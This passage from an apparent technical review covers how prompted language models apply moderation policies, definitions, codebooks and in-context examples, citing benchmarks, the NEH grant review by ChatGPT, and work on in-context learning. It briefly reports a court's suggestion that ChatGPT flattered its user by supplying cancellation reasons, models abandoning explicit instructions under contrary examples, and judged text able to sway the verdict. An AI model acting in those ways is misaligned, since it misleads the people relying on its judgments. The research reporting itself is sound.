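
Wu and Xiao also tested whether a model could supply the missing definition itself. On questions about an invented vocabulary, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 70% without definitions, 71% when it first wrote its own from general knowledge, and 97% with the original ones. Asking a model to "think about what the term means" therefore does not replace giving it the definition.

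Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, tested a more natural swap. They took five datasets of toxic or hateful messages and gave nine models definitions from other sources, all plausible accounts of toxicity or a related idea. Definitions that required an attack on somebody's identity lowered the share of flagged messages by 7 to 12 percentage points, while the broadest definitions raised it by 9 to 13 points. The models responded to the text, but they were about as confident with the wrong definition for a dataset as with the right one.

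Adding definitions, examples or both corrected only 35% of the errors that the models made when given just the name of the category. Some of the remaining errors may be disagreements with the labels rather than failures to follow instructions. One definition of hate speech taken from elsewhere gave an average accuracy of 82.6%, against 82.0% for the datasets' own definitions, which would be odd if the labels closely followed the datasets' own definitions.

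Casanova and colleagues suggest prompting each candidate model to explain the concept in its own words before choosing one, a check that needs no labelled texts. Models whose explanations were closer to a dataset's definition tended to label that dataset more accurately (a correlation of 0.41 after accounting for differences between datasets).

A simpler test is to take a model's list of rules and delete only those that an unsafe text violates, which changes the correct verdict to "safe". *LPG*, a 2026 paper on safety classifiers, reports that Qwen3-4B changed its verdict in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a model built specifically to enforce rules supplied by its users, did so in only 36%. Its specialised training had apparently made it good at spotting unsafe texts in general, whatever the list contained.

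### The same image under different policies

Image moderation has the same problem. A photograph showing nudity may be acceptable on a medical education site and forbidden on a children's site. According to *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026), developers had typically trained and tested guardrails, the models that screen content, under a single fixed policy. A guardrail could do well on such a test by recognising risky images without reading the policy.

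*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark called PolicyShiftBench to expose this. It has 265 images and 2,000 test cases, so each image appears with about 7.5 sets of policies on average. Of these images, 262 must be blocked under some policies and allowed under others.

The prompt contains one policy for each of seven kinds of risk, including nudity, violence and personal information, and the correct verdict is to block an image if any policy forbids it. To produce the labels, Song and colleagues had three vision models record facts about each image, such as whether it showed a real weapon or a medical setting, and took the majority answer. A program then applied each policy to those facts. People who labelled samples of the cases without seeing the answers agreed with the program 88% to 90% of the time.

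The main measure, the Policy Shift Score, gives a model credit only when it judges the same image correctly under two policies that require different verdicts. Blocking the image under both policies therefore earns no credit. By contrast, if half the cases are violations, a program that blocks everything still gets an F1 of about 67%, because its precision is 0.5 and its recall is 1.

| Model | F1 | Policy Shift Score |
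|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 61.0 | 2.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20.6 | 4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 49.4 | 27.4 |
| Llama Guard 4 (specialised guardrail) | 19.6 | 1.6 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-7B (specialised guardrail) | 57.9 | 10.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.8 | 18.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.6 | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 76.9 | 72.1 |

Qwen2.5-VL-3B has a higher F1 than GPT-5.4 but almost never changes its verdict correctly when the policy changes. Larger models do better, although even Gemini 3 Flash handled only about half of the policy changes correctly. The specialised guardrails scored no higher than 11, which is consistent with DynaGuard's difficulty when a rule is removed.

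PolicyShiftGuard-7B is Song and colleagues' own model. It began as Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so training raised its score from 4.8 to 72.1. They first fine-tuned it on images with sets of policies, shuffling the order and identifiers of the policies so that it couldn't learn to rely on their position. Then they trained it on boundary pairs, in which the image stays the same but one policy blocks it and the other allows it. Besides rewarding correct answers, this second stage adds a penalty:

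penalty = max(0, m − [s(block | blocking policy) − s(block | allowing policy)])

Here s is the model's score for the answer "block", and m is the minimum amount by which that score should be higher under the blocking policy than under the allowing one. Suppose m is 1 and the model scores "block" at 2.0 under the blocking policy and 1.7 under the allowing one. The gap is 0.3, which is 0.7 short of m, so the penalty is 0.7. Recognising a weapon raises both scores equally and leaves the penalty unchanged, so the model can reduce the penalty only by responding to the difference between the policies.

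Mishra and colleagues' models also learned from labelled examples, but fine-tuning barely helped them follow new definitions. The important difference seems to be whether the rule changes during training. Song and colleagues tested the method with parts removed and found the matched pairs essential for stable adaptation, which supports this explanation.

The improvement only partly carries over to policies absent from the model's training. On these, PolicyShiftGuard-7B still had the highest Policy Shift Score, which measures how well a model changes its verdict when the policy changes, with 70.4 against 55.9 for Gemini 3 Flash. But its accuracy on individual cases was only 69.9%, below Gemini's 78.3%.

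### A classifier that takes its policy as input

In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a text classifier that takes a policy and the content to classify as input and returns a verdict with its reasoning (*Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, 2025).

Our moderators could supply the threat rule, add that veiled threats count and quoted ones don't, and submit the bus message. If the verdict was wrong, they could read the reasoning, clarify the policy and try again. The reasoning helps with debugging, but OpenAI warns that it can include invented rules, so it isn't a reliable record of the policy.

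The model comes in two sizes, about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters, and anyone can download it. OpenAI based it on Safety Reasoner, an internal tool trained by rewarding judgments that matched those of human experts applying a policy.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a measure called multi-policy accuracy. The model receives several policies at once and must classify each text under all of them. One mistake makes the whole answer wrong, so the scores look low. With five policies and independent errors, a model that was 86% accurate on each policy would score 0.86⁵, or about 47%.

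| Size | Original gpt-oss model | gpt-oss-safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| 120 billion parameters | 32.5% | 46.3% |
| 20 billion parameters | 32.1% | 43.6% |

OpenAI made gpt-oss-safeguard from the gpt-oss models in the middle column. Training them to apply policies added 12 to 14 points, far more than the difference between the two sizes. Safety Reasoner scored higher still, at 52.2%. Even the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard matched gpt-5-thinking, a general-purpose model that scored 43.2%, which OpenAI found surprising for classifiers of this size. But gpt-5-thinking did slightly better on ToxicChat, a public collection of chatbot requests, with an F1 of 81.0% compared with 79.3% and 79.9% for the two gpt-oss-safeguard models.

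OpenAI appears not to have released a successor by early December 2026, but other developers have adopted the same design. *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark for policies supplied in the prompt, lists DynaGuard, GSPR and FlexGuard as similar systems. *SingGuard* (2026) extends the approach to images. Its default policy covers more than 80 types of risk, and an operator can narrow it, expand it or replace it with new rules.

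OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still be more accurate than its own system, especially for complex risks. Reasoning about every message also takes a lot of time and computation. In some recent product launches, OpenAI devoted as much as 16% of its total computation to safety reasoning. It therefore uses small, fast classifiers to flag content that might be risky, and Safety Reasoner applies the full policy only to the content they flag.

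## Vague criteria and changes of wording

A model can follow its instructions faithfully and still have to guess, because the instructions may not settle the case. Our moderators want to flag messages that threaten violence against a person. If somebody writes "I hope a bus hits you", it is unclear under that rule whether the message is a threat or a cruel wish. Two human moderators would probably discuss it and agree on an answer for next time. A prompted model has to answer "Yes" or "No" immediately, so it relies on what "threaten" usually means in the text it was trained on.

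### An undefined criterion applied to 1,162 grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a US federal agency that funds scholarship, museums and archives. In January 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to end grants connected with "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI). NEH staff rated the grants awarded since January 2021 as high, medium, low or "N/A" for their connection to DEI and related subjects. Two employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Trump had created that year, then took over the review.

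One of them, Justin Fox, used ChatGPT to look for DEI in the grants that staff had rated "N/A". According to the American Historical Association's *Plaintiffs' Statement of Undisputed Material Facts* (2026), a filing in the lawsuit that followed, he submitted 1,162 grant descriptions with the question "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The prompt also asked for a factual response of under 120 characters that began with "Yes." or "No.", followed by a brief explanation, and didn't use the phrases "this initiative" or "this description". Fox didn't define DEI, and neither he nor his colleague consulted the grant applications.

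The court filing describes a combined list of 1,057 grants that ChatGPT had flagged or NEH staff had already rated as a DEI risk. News reports have given 1,057 as the number flagged, and *DOGE cancelled a $349,000 grant to replace a museum's HVAC* (Rogelberg, 2026) presents it as ChatGPT's total out of 1,163. The filing gives no separate count for ChatGPT, but it mentions about 400 grants that neither staff nor ChatGPT had flagged. If all of those were among the 1,162, ChatGPT flagged at most about 760, or two thirds.

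Rogelberg counted eleven descriptions that were about heating and ventilation equipment, and ChatGPT flagged two of them. Its explanation for flagging a grant to the High Point Museum in North Carolina was that better preservation would help give "diverse audiences" more access to the collections. The other grant was for a museum in Vermont, and the explanation cited environmental sustainability. In the American Historical Association's *Exhibit 21* (2026), the reason given for flagging a flood-recovery grant is that it would support a collections intern.

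The words "at all" probably explain many of these answers. Almost any museum project relates to the public somehow, and the public is diverse, so a model can usually find a connection. The explanations aren't good evidence of how ChatGPT reached its answers, though, because the prompt required it to answer "Yes" or "No" before explaining.

Fox testified that his own definition covered any grant about a particular minority group, whether defined by ethnicity, culture, race, gender or religion. Neither heating grant fits that definition. Nor does a history of the plastics industry's influence on city building codes, which ChatGPT also flagged, according to the opinion of the federal court for the Southern District of New York (2026). Including the definition in the prompt would have given ChatGPT a much clearer rule to apply.

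We can't calculate an error rate from this case because there are no agreed labels. A project to digitise African-American newspapers is DEI by Fox's definition, but NEH's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, testified that it wasn't. We can't use the staff ratings as labels either, because every grant that Fox submitted was rated "N/A" and every "Yes" would therefore count as a mistake.

Fox had also searched grant descriptions for keywords, separately from his use of ChatGPT. His keywords included "tribal", "melting pot", "equality" and "gay", but not "white" or "heterosexual", and he used them to compile lists he called "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". A keyword list is crude, but anybody who has it can work out which grants it will match. Fox's prompt didn't make clear which grants ChatGPT would pick out, and he testified that he didn't know how ChatGPT understood "DEI".

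In April 2025, DOGE cancelled more than 1,400 grants, including most of those that nobody had flagged, so a "No" from ChatGPT gave a grant little protection. Judge Colleen McMahon ruled for the plaintiffs on 7 May 2026. According to the Authors Guild (2026), one of the plaintiffs, she found that the cancellations violated the First Amendment and the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. McMahon ordered the government to rescind the cancellations but did not order immediate payment.

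The government had argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any viewpoint discrimination. According to SDNY Blog, McMahon rejected this argument because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and set the criterion. A better definition would therefore have made the labels more predictable, but the cancellations would still have been unlawful.

McMahon also suggested that ChatGPT might have inferred that Fox wanted reasons to cancel grants and supplied them to please him. That is possible, but the court didn't test it, and the nine heating grants that ChatGPT didn't flag suggest it wasn't agreeing every time.

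### Gaps and contradictions in codebooks

Long codebooks also leave some cases undecided. In *When F1 Is Not Enough*, Tai and Li (2026) used a model's errors to audit two published codebooks. For each common type of error, they read five to ten of the affected documents and decided what had gone wrong. They reworded the codebook only if its text was incomplete, ambiguous or contradictory. They left it unchanged if the model had ignored a clear rule, if the human labels were inconsistent, or if a fix would have required a new decision about what the category should mean.

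Their first codebook was BFRS, the one on political violence in Pakistan that Halterman and Keith had used. Llama-3.3-70B did worst on the category "Other", labelling 30% of the documents in it as assassinations. The codebook defines an assassination as a deliberate attack on a particular person. But a clarification further down also applies the label to reports of a body with bullet wounds or signs of torture. If the death is unexplained, it may not meet the definition.

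Tai and Li changed the clarification so that it applies only if the report indicates that somebody had singled out the victim. They also rewrote "Other", previously a catch-all category, to give two explicit conditions for using it. On 1,045 new documents, Llama's F1 for "Other" rose from 0.43 to 0.54. F1 for riots rose from 0.73 to 0.77, although the entry for riots hadn't changed. Macro-F1, the average across all 12 categories, barely changed, so it didn't reflect these improvements. The same edits helped a second model, Gemma-4-31B.

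The two models differed more on the second codebook, which classifies politicians' statements about European Council summits as claiming credit, sharing credit, shifting blame or merely describing. One passage of the codebook treats statements that Europe "must" or "should" do something as descriptive, while another allows credit for future actions, so a sentence that credits the EU with something it should do next fits both passages. Llama overused "descriptive". Of the 70 statements it put there in the first sample, 29 belonged in other categories. Gemma's problem category, according to the audit, was shared credit.

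| Revision | Effect on Llama | Effect on Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| "Must" and "should" statements are descriptive only if they credit nobody in particular | Macro-F1 up from 0.651 to 0.679 | No comparable gain |
| New wording for shared credit, based on Gemma's errors | F1 for shared credit down 0.029, macro-F1 down 0.035 | F1 for shared credit up 0.044 |

So a clarification that helps one model can hurt another. People also struggle with this codebook. Its original coders reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but only after several rounds of training. Independent coders who had only the published text reached about 0.43. The original team had presumably settled many borderline cases in conversation without writing the answers down.

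Some errors came from inconsistent human labels rather than the wording. Llama identified fewer than half of the government attacks on civilians, but Tai and Li found that near-identical reports of soldiers destroying suspected militants' houses had different human labels, so no codebook could reproduce both. They also caution that a higher F1 shows that the new text reproduces the existing labels better, not necessarily that it captures the concept better.

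### Rewording without a change of meaning

Rewording an instruction can change the labels even when the meaning stays the same, and borderline texts are the most likely to be affected. Suppose, with invented numbers, that replacing "threaten" with "make a threat of" lowers the log-odds of "Yes" by 0.3 for every message. A message whose probability of "Yes" was 0.95 drops to 0.93 and keeps its label, while one at 0.52 drops to 0.45 and switches to "No". Vague criteria tend to put many messages near 0.5, so labels based on them are often sensitive to wording.

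Messages near 0.5 can also get different labels from the same prompt. If the software picks the answer at random according to the model's probabilities, a message at 0.52 will get a "Yes" only about half the time. *Case as Judge* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of inconsistency as a particular problem for borderline content. Always taking the most probable answer largely prevents it, but the label can still change if the prompt is reworded.

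In an early study of wording, *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models* (2023), Sun, Shaib and Wallace had 36 graduate students in language processing write new instructions for standard tasks. They compared these with instructions used in the models' training. Across five models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, accuracy averaged 2 to 6 points lower with the new instructions.

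Scores fell most on classification tasks. Alpaca-7B fell from 32% to 16% on tasks with several categories, and a version of T0 fell from 66% to 55% on yes-or-no tasks. In a further test, the largest Flan-T5 model (11 billion parameters) did better with a familiar instruction for the wrong task than with an unfamiliar one for the right task. This suggests that the model was responding partly to the form of the instruction rather than its content.

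Those models are old, but the problem persists. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) reviews later work, including a benchmark on which even strong open models did substantially worse with the least favourable of several equivalent prompts, and it was often hard to predict which prompt that would be. The order of the categories matters too, as He and colleagues found when they reversed their codebook.

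*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) measures sensitivity in 50 open models, using five prompt templates for multiple-choice questions. It compares how combinations of words in the question affect the model's output under each template, which can reveal a difference even when two templates lead to the same answer. The results suggest that sensitivity has several causes.

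Part of the measured sensitivity may come from how researchers score the answers. If a program looks for the word "Yes" and a change of wording leads the model to reply "This is a threat" instead, the program counts an error although the model's judgment hasn't changed. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) finds that scoring by fixed text patterns or by the probabilities of candidate answers often exaggerates sensitivity. When another language model scored the answers instead, much of the variation disappeared, and its scores agreed closely with human annotators' scores.

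This is a good reason to distrust some of the larger published figures, possibly including some of Sun and colleagues'. But it doesn't explain the changes in Tai and Li's audit, where Llama returned its labels in a fixed format that the software could read for every document, so the labels themselves must have changed. A reply that the software misreads is still a practical failure for a moderator, though it's easier to fix than a changed label.

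### The objection to moderating by prompt

Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, object to handing a written policy to a general-purpose model. One of their arguments is that a moderator's prompt is usually only one layer in a stack of instructions. The company that developed the model may have put its own instructions above that prompt, and those take priority in a conflict, so moderators only partly control which rules the model applies. The text being judged also reaches the model through the same channel as the instructions, so it can influence the verdict.

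Neumann and colleagues also argue that humans should make moderation decisions, with models only assisting, and that users should be able to contest those decisions. Moderators on a volunteer-run forum discuss difficult posts, hear appeals and revise the rules as the community changes. If a model applies the rules, the volunteers get less practice at this. They may also start to rewrite the rules in whatever form the model handles best, or keep the prompt secret so that people can't work around it.

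The paper offers no experiments, and its technical argument is weaker for models such as gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI trained specifically to apply a supplied policy. Feature-based classifiers are hardly better for public debate, since their rule is a list of weights that few users could interpret. But the argument about responsibility doesn't depend on accuracy. In the case of the grants, McMahon similarly held the government responsible for a classification it had delegated to ChatGPT.

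### Testing and repairing an instruction

The easiest fix is to write down the definition that people already have in mind, and what to do when a text doesn't contain enough information. Tai and Li's revisions are direct evidence that such rules can work. Our moderators could add that a wish for someone to be harmed counts as a threat only if the writer suggests that they or someone they know will cause the harm. This would settle the bus example and make it easier for the moderators to notice if they disagree.

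Rules can't anticipate every case, so Lu and colleagues use precedents. Their system, built for the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu, turns each post into a structured summary and finds the 16 most similar cases in a library of 40,000 labelled ones. Each case that is similar enough gets one vote, and if none is, a person decides. When the policy changes, staff update the library's labels and settings but don't change the models. Lu and colleagues report that the system beat prompting and fine-tuning both before and after a policy change that altered the labels of 10,000 posts. They call it "training-free", but they trained the summariser on 100,000 annotated posts and the library needs labels too, so the system is still a classifier that learns from examples, which staff can easily edit.

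Moderators can try several wordings without labelling any messages. If five versions of the instruction give a message the same label, the moderators can be more confident that the label doesn't depend on phrasing, although all five could share the same mistake. If the labels differ, the message is worth checking by hand, and a cluster of similar disagreements may point to a gap in the rule. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* describes work by Errica and colleagues that uses such variation to find difficult texts and problematic categories. People who can train the model can also make it less sensitive to phrasing. Sun and colleagues did so consistently by training extra prompt parameters so that equivalent instructions produced similar internal representations.

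A labelled check set is the only one of these remedies that shows whether a revision brought the labels closer to what people want. It should be separate from the texts used to find the problem, because a rule written to fix ten particular messages will naturally do well on those ten. Tai and Li give a rough way to choose its size. Suppose the revision corrects errors in a share p of the n documents in a category and introduces no new ones. The improvement is p, and its standard error is roughly √(p / n). For a conventional statistical test to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, it should be about 2.8 times its standard error:

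p / √(p / n) = √(np) ≥ 2.8, so np ≥ 7.8

The check set therefore needs to contain about eight of the errors that the revision fixes. That takes about 100 documents from a category if 8% of them have the error, and about 800 if 1% do. Finding the problem takes fewer labels. When Tai and Li repeatedly drew 20 documents per category from their BFRS development sample, "Other" was still the weakest category in 96% of the draws.

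## How labelled examples in the prompt steer the model

Moderators who label messages to check an instruction can also put a few other labelled messages in the prompt as examples. These may indicate which previously learned task the model should perform. For instance, two film reviews labelled "positive" and "negative" are enough to suggest sentiment classification. Or the model may use the examples to learn a new mapping from texts to labels, such as a forum's private code in which "7" means a threat and "4" means a joke.

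### Weighing candidate rules

Researchers often describe both of these as a form of Bayesian inference. On this account, the model has a range of candidate tasks from pretraining, weights each one by how well it fits the prompt, and averages their answers:

p(y | x, examples) = Σₜ p(y | x, t) · p(t | x, examples)

Here x is the new message, y is a label and t is a candidate task. Suppose the prompt has no instruction and there are only two candidates. The threat rule flags messages that threaten violence against a person, and the keyword rule flags messages that contain any form of "kill". Each starts with a weight of 0.5, and under either rule, each label has a 10% chance of being wrong. The new message is the bus message, which only the threat rule flags.

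| Examples in the prompt | Odds, threat rule to keyword rule | Probability of "Yes" for the bus message |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 1 | 0.50 |
| Open threat: Yes | 1 to 1 | 0.50 |
| The same, plus workout message: No | 9 to 1 | 0.82 |
| The same, plus news report: No | 81 to 1 | 0.89 |

The open threat leaves the odds between the two rules unchanged, because both flag it. The workout message contains "killing", so the label "No" has a probability of 0.9 under the threat rule and 0.1 under the keyword rule, which multiplies the odds in favour of the threat rule by nine. The news report multiplies them by nine again. The threat rule then has a weight of 81/82, or 0.988. For a new message on which the rules disagree, the probability of the threat rule's label is 0.988 × 0.9 + 0.012 × 0.1 = 0.89. If all three examples had been open threats, that probability would still be 0.50.

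In this scheme, an instruction changes the starting weights, and a new mapping is a rule that starts with a tiny weight. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues tested a version of this in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025). In their model, the evidence from N examples grows more slowly than N:

log odds = log starting odds + γN^(1−α)

Suppose a rule that swaps two labels starts at odds of 1,000 to 1 against, and a single example multiplies its odds by nine. If α = 0, every example counts fully, and the rule becomes more likely than not after four examples. If α = 0.5, this takes ten examples.

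One test used sentences about finance, with the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative" rotated so that each had a new meaning. Llama-3.1-8B learned the rotation, but it needed many more examples than it did to adopt a persona. The formula's predictions for conditions left out of the fitting correlated with the model's behaviour at 0.96. This is impressive, but the formula has four adjustable parameters for each dataset and model, and many gradual learning processes produce the same S-shaped curve. The fit shows that the model behaves roughly like a Bayesian learner, but it does not show what the network computes.

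### Task vectors

If a model first identifies the task and then applies it, its activations should represent the task independently of the particular input. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for such a representation using simple word tasks, such as giving a word's opposite or a country's capital. They recorded the outputs of attention heads, the parts of a network that carry information between tokens, while the model read correct examples. Then they shuffled the answers in the examples and put the recorded outputs back one head at a time to find which heads did most to restore the right answer. They added up those heads' average outputs to get one vector per task.

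Adding the vector to Llama 2 70B's activations, with no examples in the prompt, raised average accuracy on six tasks from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures cover only items that the model gets right with ten examples, so the vector supplied most of what the examples had contributed. The vector also worked in ordinary sentences: after a phrase such as "The word 'x' means", the smaller GPT-J gave the word's opposite 55% of the time with the vector and 1.5% without it.

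*Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2026) replaces t in the Bayesian formula with a vector like this. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) links task vectors to Bayesian inference more directly. In networks trained on a known set of tasks, the activations combined task vectors with approximately the correct Bayesian weights, at least on sequences like those in training.

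This is good evidence that models identify familiar tasks, but weaker evidence about how they learn new mappings. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, found that different attention heads handle different parts of classification. Some push the activations towards the set of labels in the examples, so that the model answers "positive" or "negative" rather than something else. Others move the activations towards the correct label within that set. Induction heads, which look for earlier occurrences of a token and copy whatever followed it, mostly belonged to the first group. Copying therefore seems to help the model more with identifying the allowed answers than with choosing the right one.

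### Random labels

In 2022, Min and colleagues reported that assigning random labels to the examples barely lowered accuracy. This was surprising because such examples don't show which label belongs to which text. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (Chlon and Huang, 2026) explains the result by noting that the examples still specify the format, the set of labels and the subject area. A model that can already classify sentiment may need only that information from the examples.

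Unlabelled examples can make a model perform worse than no examples at all. In *Seeing the Unseen* (Wu, Guo and Mi, 2026), Mistral-7B had to detect advertising for illegal goods and services. It flagged 8% of harmless texts when the prompt contained 32 labelled examples, but 42% when it contained 32 unlabelled ones. Its F1 with the unlabelled examples was also lower than with no examples.

Random labels can also do more damage than the 2022 result suggests. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave small language models eight examples, each of which labelled a description such as "barks, fetches sticks" with one of four animals. Accuracy was 78% to 92% with correct, balanced labels and 45% to 73% with random labels, which is still well above guessing.

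When all eight examples had the same wrong label, accuracy fell to 0%. In a two-animal version, six models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters scored at most 12%. The models seemed to treat the labels in the examples as the complete list of permitted answers. When those labels were nonsense words such as "foo" and "vex", the models gave the correct animal a probability below 0.2%.

The nonsense result can fit the Bayesian account, because "answer with one of these words" is a reasonable candidate task and the examples fit it. Liu considers the result inconsistent with that account, since no sensible task has those labels. The effect of example order is harder to reconcile with the account, because order makes no difference in the Bayesian calculation above. One correct example among seven misleading ones raised accuracy from 0% to 100% when it came last, and had no effect when it came first.

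Liu's main experiments used models without instruction tuning. In an instruction-tuned Llama model, the usual chat format reduced the gap between prompts with balanced examples and prompts with same-label examples to 18 points, so the problem is probably much milder in ordinary use.

### Swapped labels

Consistently swapping the labels is a better test of whether examples can teach a new mapping. If positive reviews are labelled "negative" and negative reviews "positive", a model that learns from the examples should give the opposite of its usual answers. In 2023, Wei and colleagues found that models about as large as GPT-3 could eventually do this, while smaller models kept to the labels' usual meanings.

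Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight newer models with 1 to 12 billion parameters and concluded that they can't follow swapped labels either. The main evidence is a score of exactly zero, but any model would get zero because the score counts only answers that match both the true label and the swapped one, which is impossible.

The paper reports that, with eight examples with swapped labels in the prompt, 53% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers followed the swap on single sentences from film reviews, but only 21% did on news topics. The prompt also contained an instruction to classify the sentiment or topic as usual, which the examples contradicted, so in some of the "failures" the model may have been following that instruction.

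Small models can learn to use swapped labels if the prompt contains enough examples. When Wu and colleagues swapped "benign" and "illicit", Mistral-7B did badly with fewer than 16 examples, but with 32 or more it did about as well as with the normal labels. Arbitrary codes such as "A" and "B" followed the same pattern. In a version with 13 categories, however, meaningful names worked much better than codes at every number of examples. The forum with its private code would therefore do better to use ordinary words in the prompt and convert the answers afterwards.

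Some label swaps remain difficult to teach with examples in the prompt. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) used a puzzle about whether a series of steps leads back to the start, with the answers "Yes" and "No" swapped. Prompt examples worked very poorly, and fine-tuning worked much better.

All the models with known sizes in these newer tests are small. GPT-6 Astra used redefined words almost perfectly in Wu and Xiao's test, which suggests that the strongest models would adapt faster, although that test supplied definitions instead of examples. Adapting quickly isn't always desirable, because the examples may be wrong. *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026) describes work by Camassa and Shiller in which repeated contrary examples led models to abandon an explicit instruction. Scores on standard capability benchmarks poorly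 predicted which models would do so.

### Learning the wrong feature from examples

When the examples define the rule, several rules may fit them, so a prompted model faces the same difficulty as a trained classifier. Roussinov, Sharoff and Puchnina (2024), in *Controlling Out-of-Domain Gaps in LLMs for Genre Classification and Generated Text Detection*, measured how much this can reduce accuracy. The two tasks were telling two genres apart, such as reviews and news, and separating human-written texts from machine-written ones.

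Each prompt contained five labelled examples. For each of 25 topics, the researchers tested the models on ten texts about that topic, once with examples on the same topic and once with examples on other topics. They left out any description of the categories so that the models would have to work out the rule from the examples. For comparison, they fine-tuned BERT on the same kind of examples on other topics.

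| Model and task | Same-topic examples | Off-topic examples | Off-topic examples with detailed instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, genre | 90.4% | 68.8% | 76.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus, genre | 85.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, genre | 84.4% | 75.6% | 82.0% |
| BERT, fine-tuned, genre | – | 64.4% | – |
| GPT-4o, machine-written text | 82.8% | 65.2% | 85.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, machine-written text | 87.6% | 73.2% | 82.0% |
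| BERT, fine-tuned, machine-written text | – | 62.0% | – |

When GPT-4o had to infer the rule from only a handful of off-topic examples, it lost about 22 points on genre and 18 on machine-written text. It was then only three or four points better than BERT, a far smaller and older network, so most of the prompted model's advantage had disappeared.

If the example reviews are about phones and the example news stories are about elections, sorting texts by "phones or elections" fits the labels as well as sorting them by "review or news", but it is useless for texts about sport. The remedy was to prevent this with detailed instructions to consider features such as tone, sentence structure and purpose, and to ignore topic and length. Shorter instructions, which only named genre as the criterion or ruled out topic, raised GPT-4o's score by just one to three points.

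The explanation is plausible, and Roussinov and colleagues found that models tended to be more accurate when the criteria they wrote down relied less on topic. But the drop may also occur because a film review is a better guide to another film review than a phone review is, even for a model that ignores topic. The detailed instructions also helped by describing genre. Removing the list of stylistic features lowered GPT-4o's genre score from 76.0% to 72.8%, while removing the explanation of what counted as topical lowered it to 74.4%.

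The experiment used models from 2024 and left out the category descriptions that a moderator would normally provide. It is therefore close to a worst case for prompting, but a common one, since people often paste in a few examples and hope the model will infer the categories.

Examples can also affect how readily a model uses each label. *Bias and Reliability in Learning-Style Inference from Student–AI Dialogues* (2026) had GPT-4o sort students into "sensing" and "intuitive" learners from their conversations with an AI tutor. GPT-4o was already biased towards "sensing", and examples increased that bias. With examples, it correctly labelled 112 of 114 sensing learners but none of the 39 intuitive ones. Its accuracy was 73%, below the 75% it would have achieved by always answering "sensing".

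*Supervision versus Demonstration-Based In-Context Learning for Multiword Expression Classification* (2026) tested three models on recognising phrases such as "take a walk", in which the verb adds little meaning. Without examples, the models tended to answer "no" to everything. Adding one positive and one negative example for each of several verbs to the prompt largely corrected this bias. Two of the models reached 84% to 86% accuracy, but the third, Llama 3.1 8B, then answered "yes" too often.

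### Retrieved examples and copied labels

Retrieving similar labelled texts for each new message usually improves accuracy, but in the audit by Mishra and colleagues, a simple vote among the retrieved labels produced most of that improvement. The language model added most to accuracy when the vote was close.

If a model can do well by repeating the labels of similar examples in its prompt, training it on such prompts may teach it to copy. Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Contrast Matters* on translation, database queries and semantic parsing, which turns a request into a structured command. They fine-tuned four open models on prompts containing worked examples and varied how similar those examples were to the item the model had to solve.

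- Models trained with random examples largely stopped using examples. Their accuracy hardly improved even when the prompt contained a close match.
- Models trained with the closest matches used them well, but were usually weaker on items without a close match and somewhat more inclined to copy.
- Models trained on a mixture did well in both situations and showed less copying. The mixture included prompts with one close match among random examples, so the model had to work out which example was relevant.

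Malu and colleagues measured copying by shuffling the answers among the examples and checking whether the model's output resembled an answer attached to an unrelated text. They describe this as a stress test, and no real prompt looks like it. The effect was mild. Copying could be easier in classification, where the answer is one word that may appear several times in the prompt, but they didn't test this because their outputs were whole sentences or queries.

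### Choosing the examples

The calculation with the threat and keyword rules suggests choosing examples on which plausible rules disagree. Our moderators could pair the bus message, labelled "Yes", with "I know which bus your daughter takes, so I'll meet her at the stop", labelled "No". The two messages share most of their words, so a rule based on "bus" or "daughter" can't fit both labels. For the same reason, each label should appear with varied topics and lengths.

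The examples should include every label they are meant to teach at least once, but covering every kind of case matters less than one might expect. Mishra and colleagues found that Mistral-7B scored 0.55 on the Manifesto texts with the eight nearest examples and 0.51 with 98 examples that covered every category. When Wu and colleagues left each of 12 kinds of illegal advertising out of the examples in turn, performance dropped by less than 6% for more than half of the kinds. The model could presumably recognise weapons advertising from examples about drugs.

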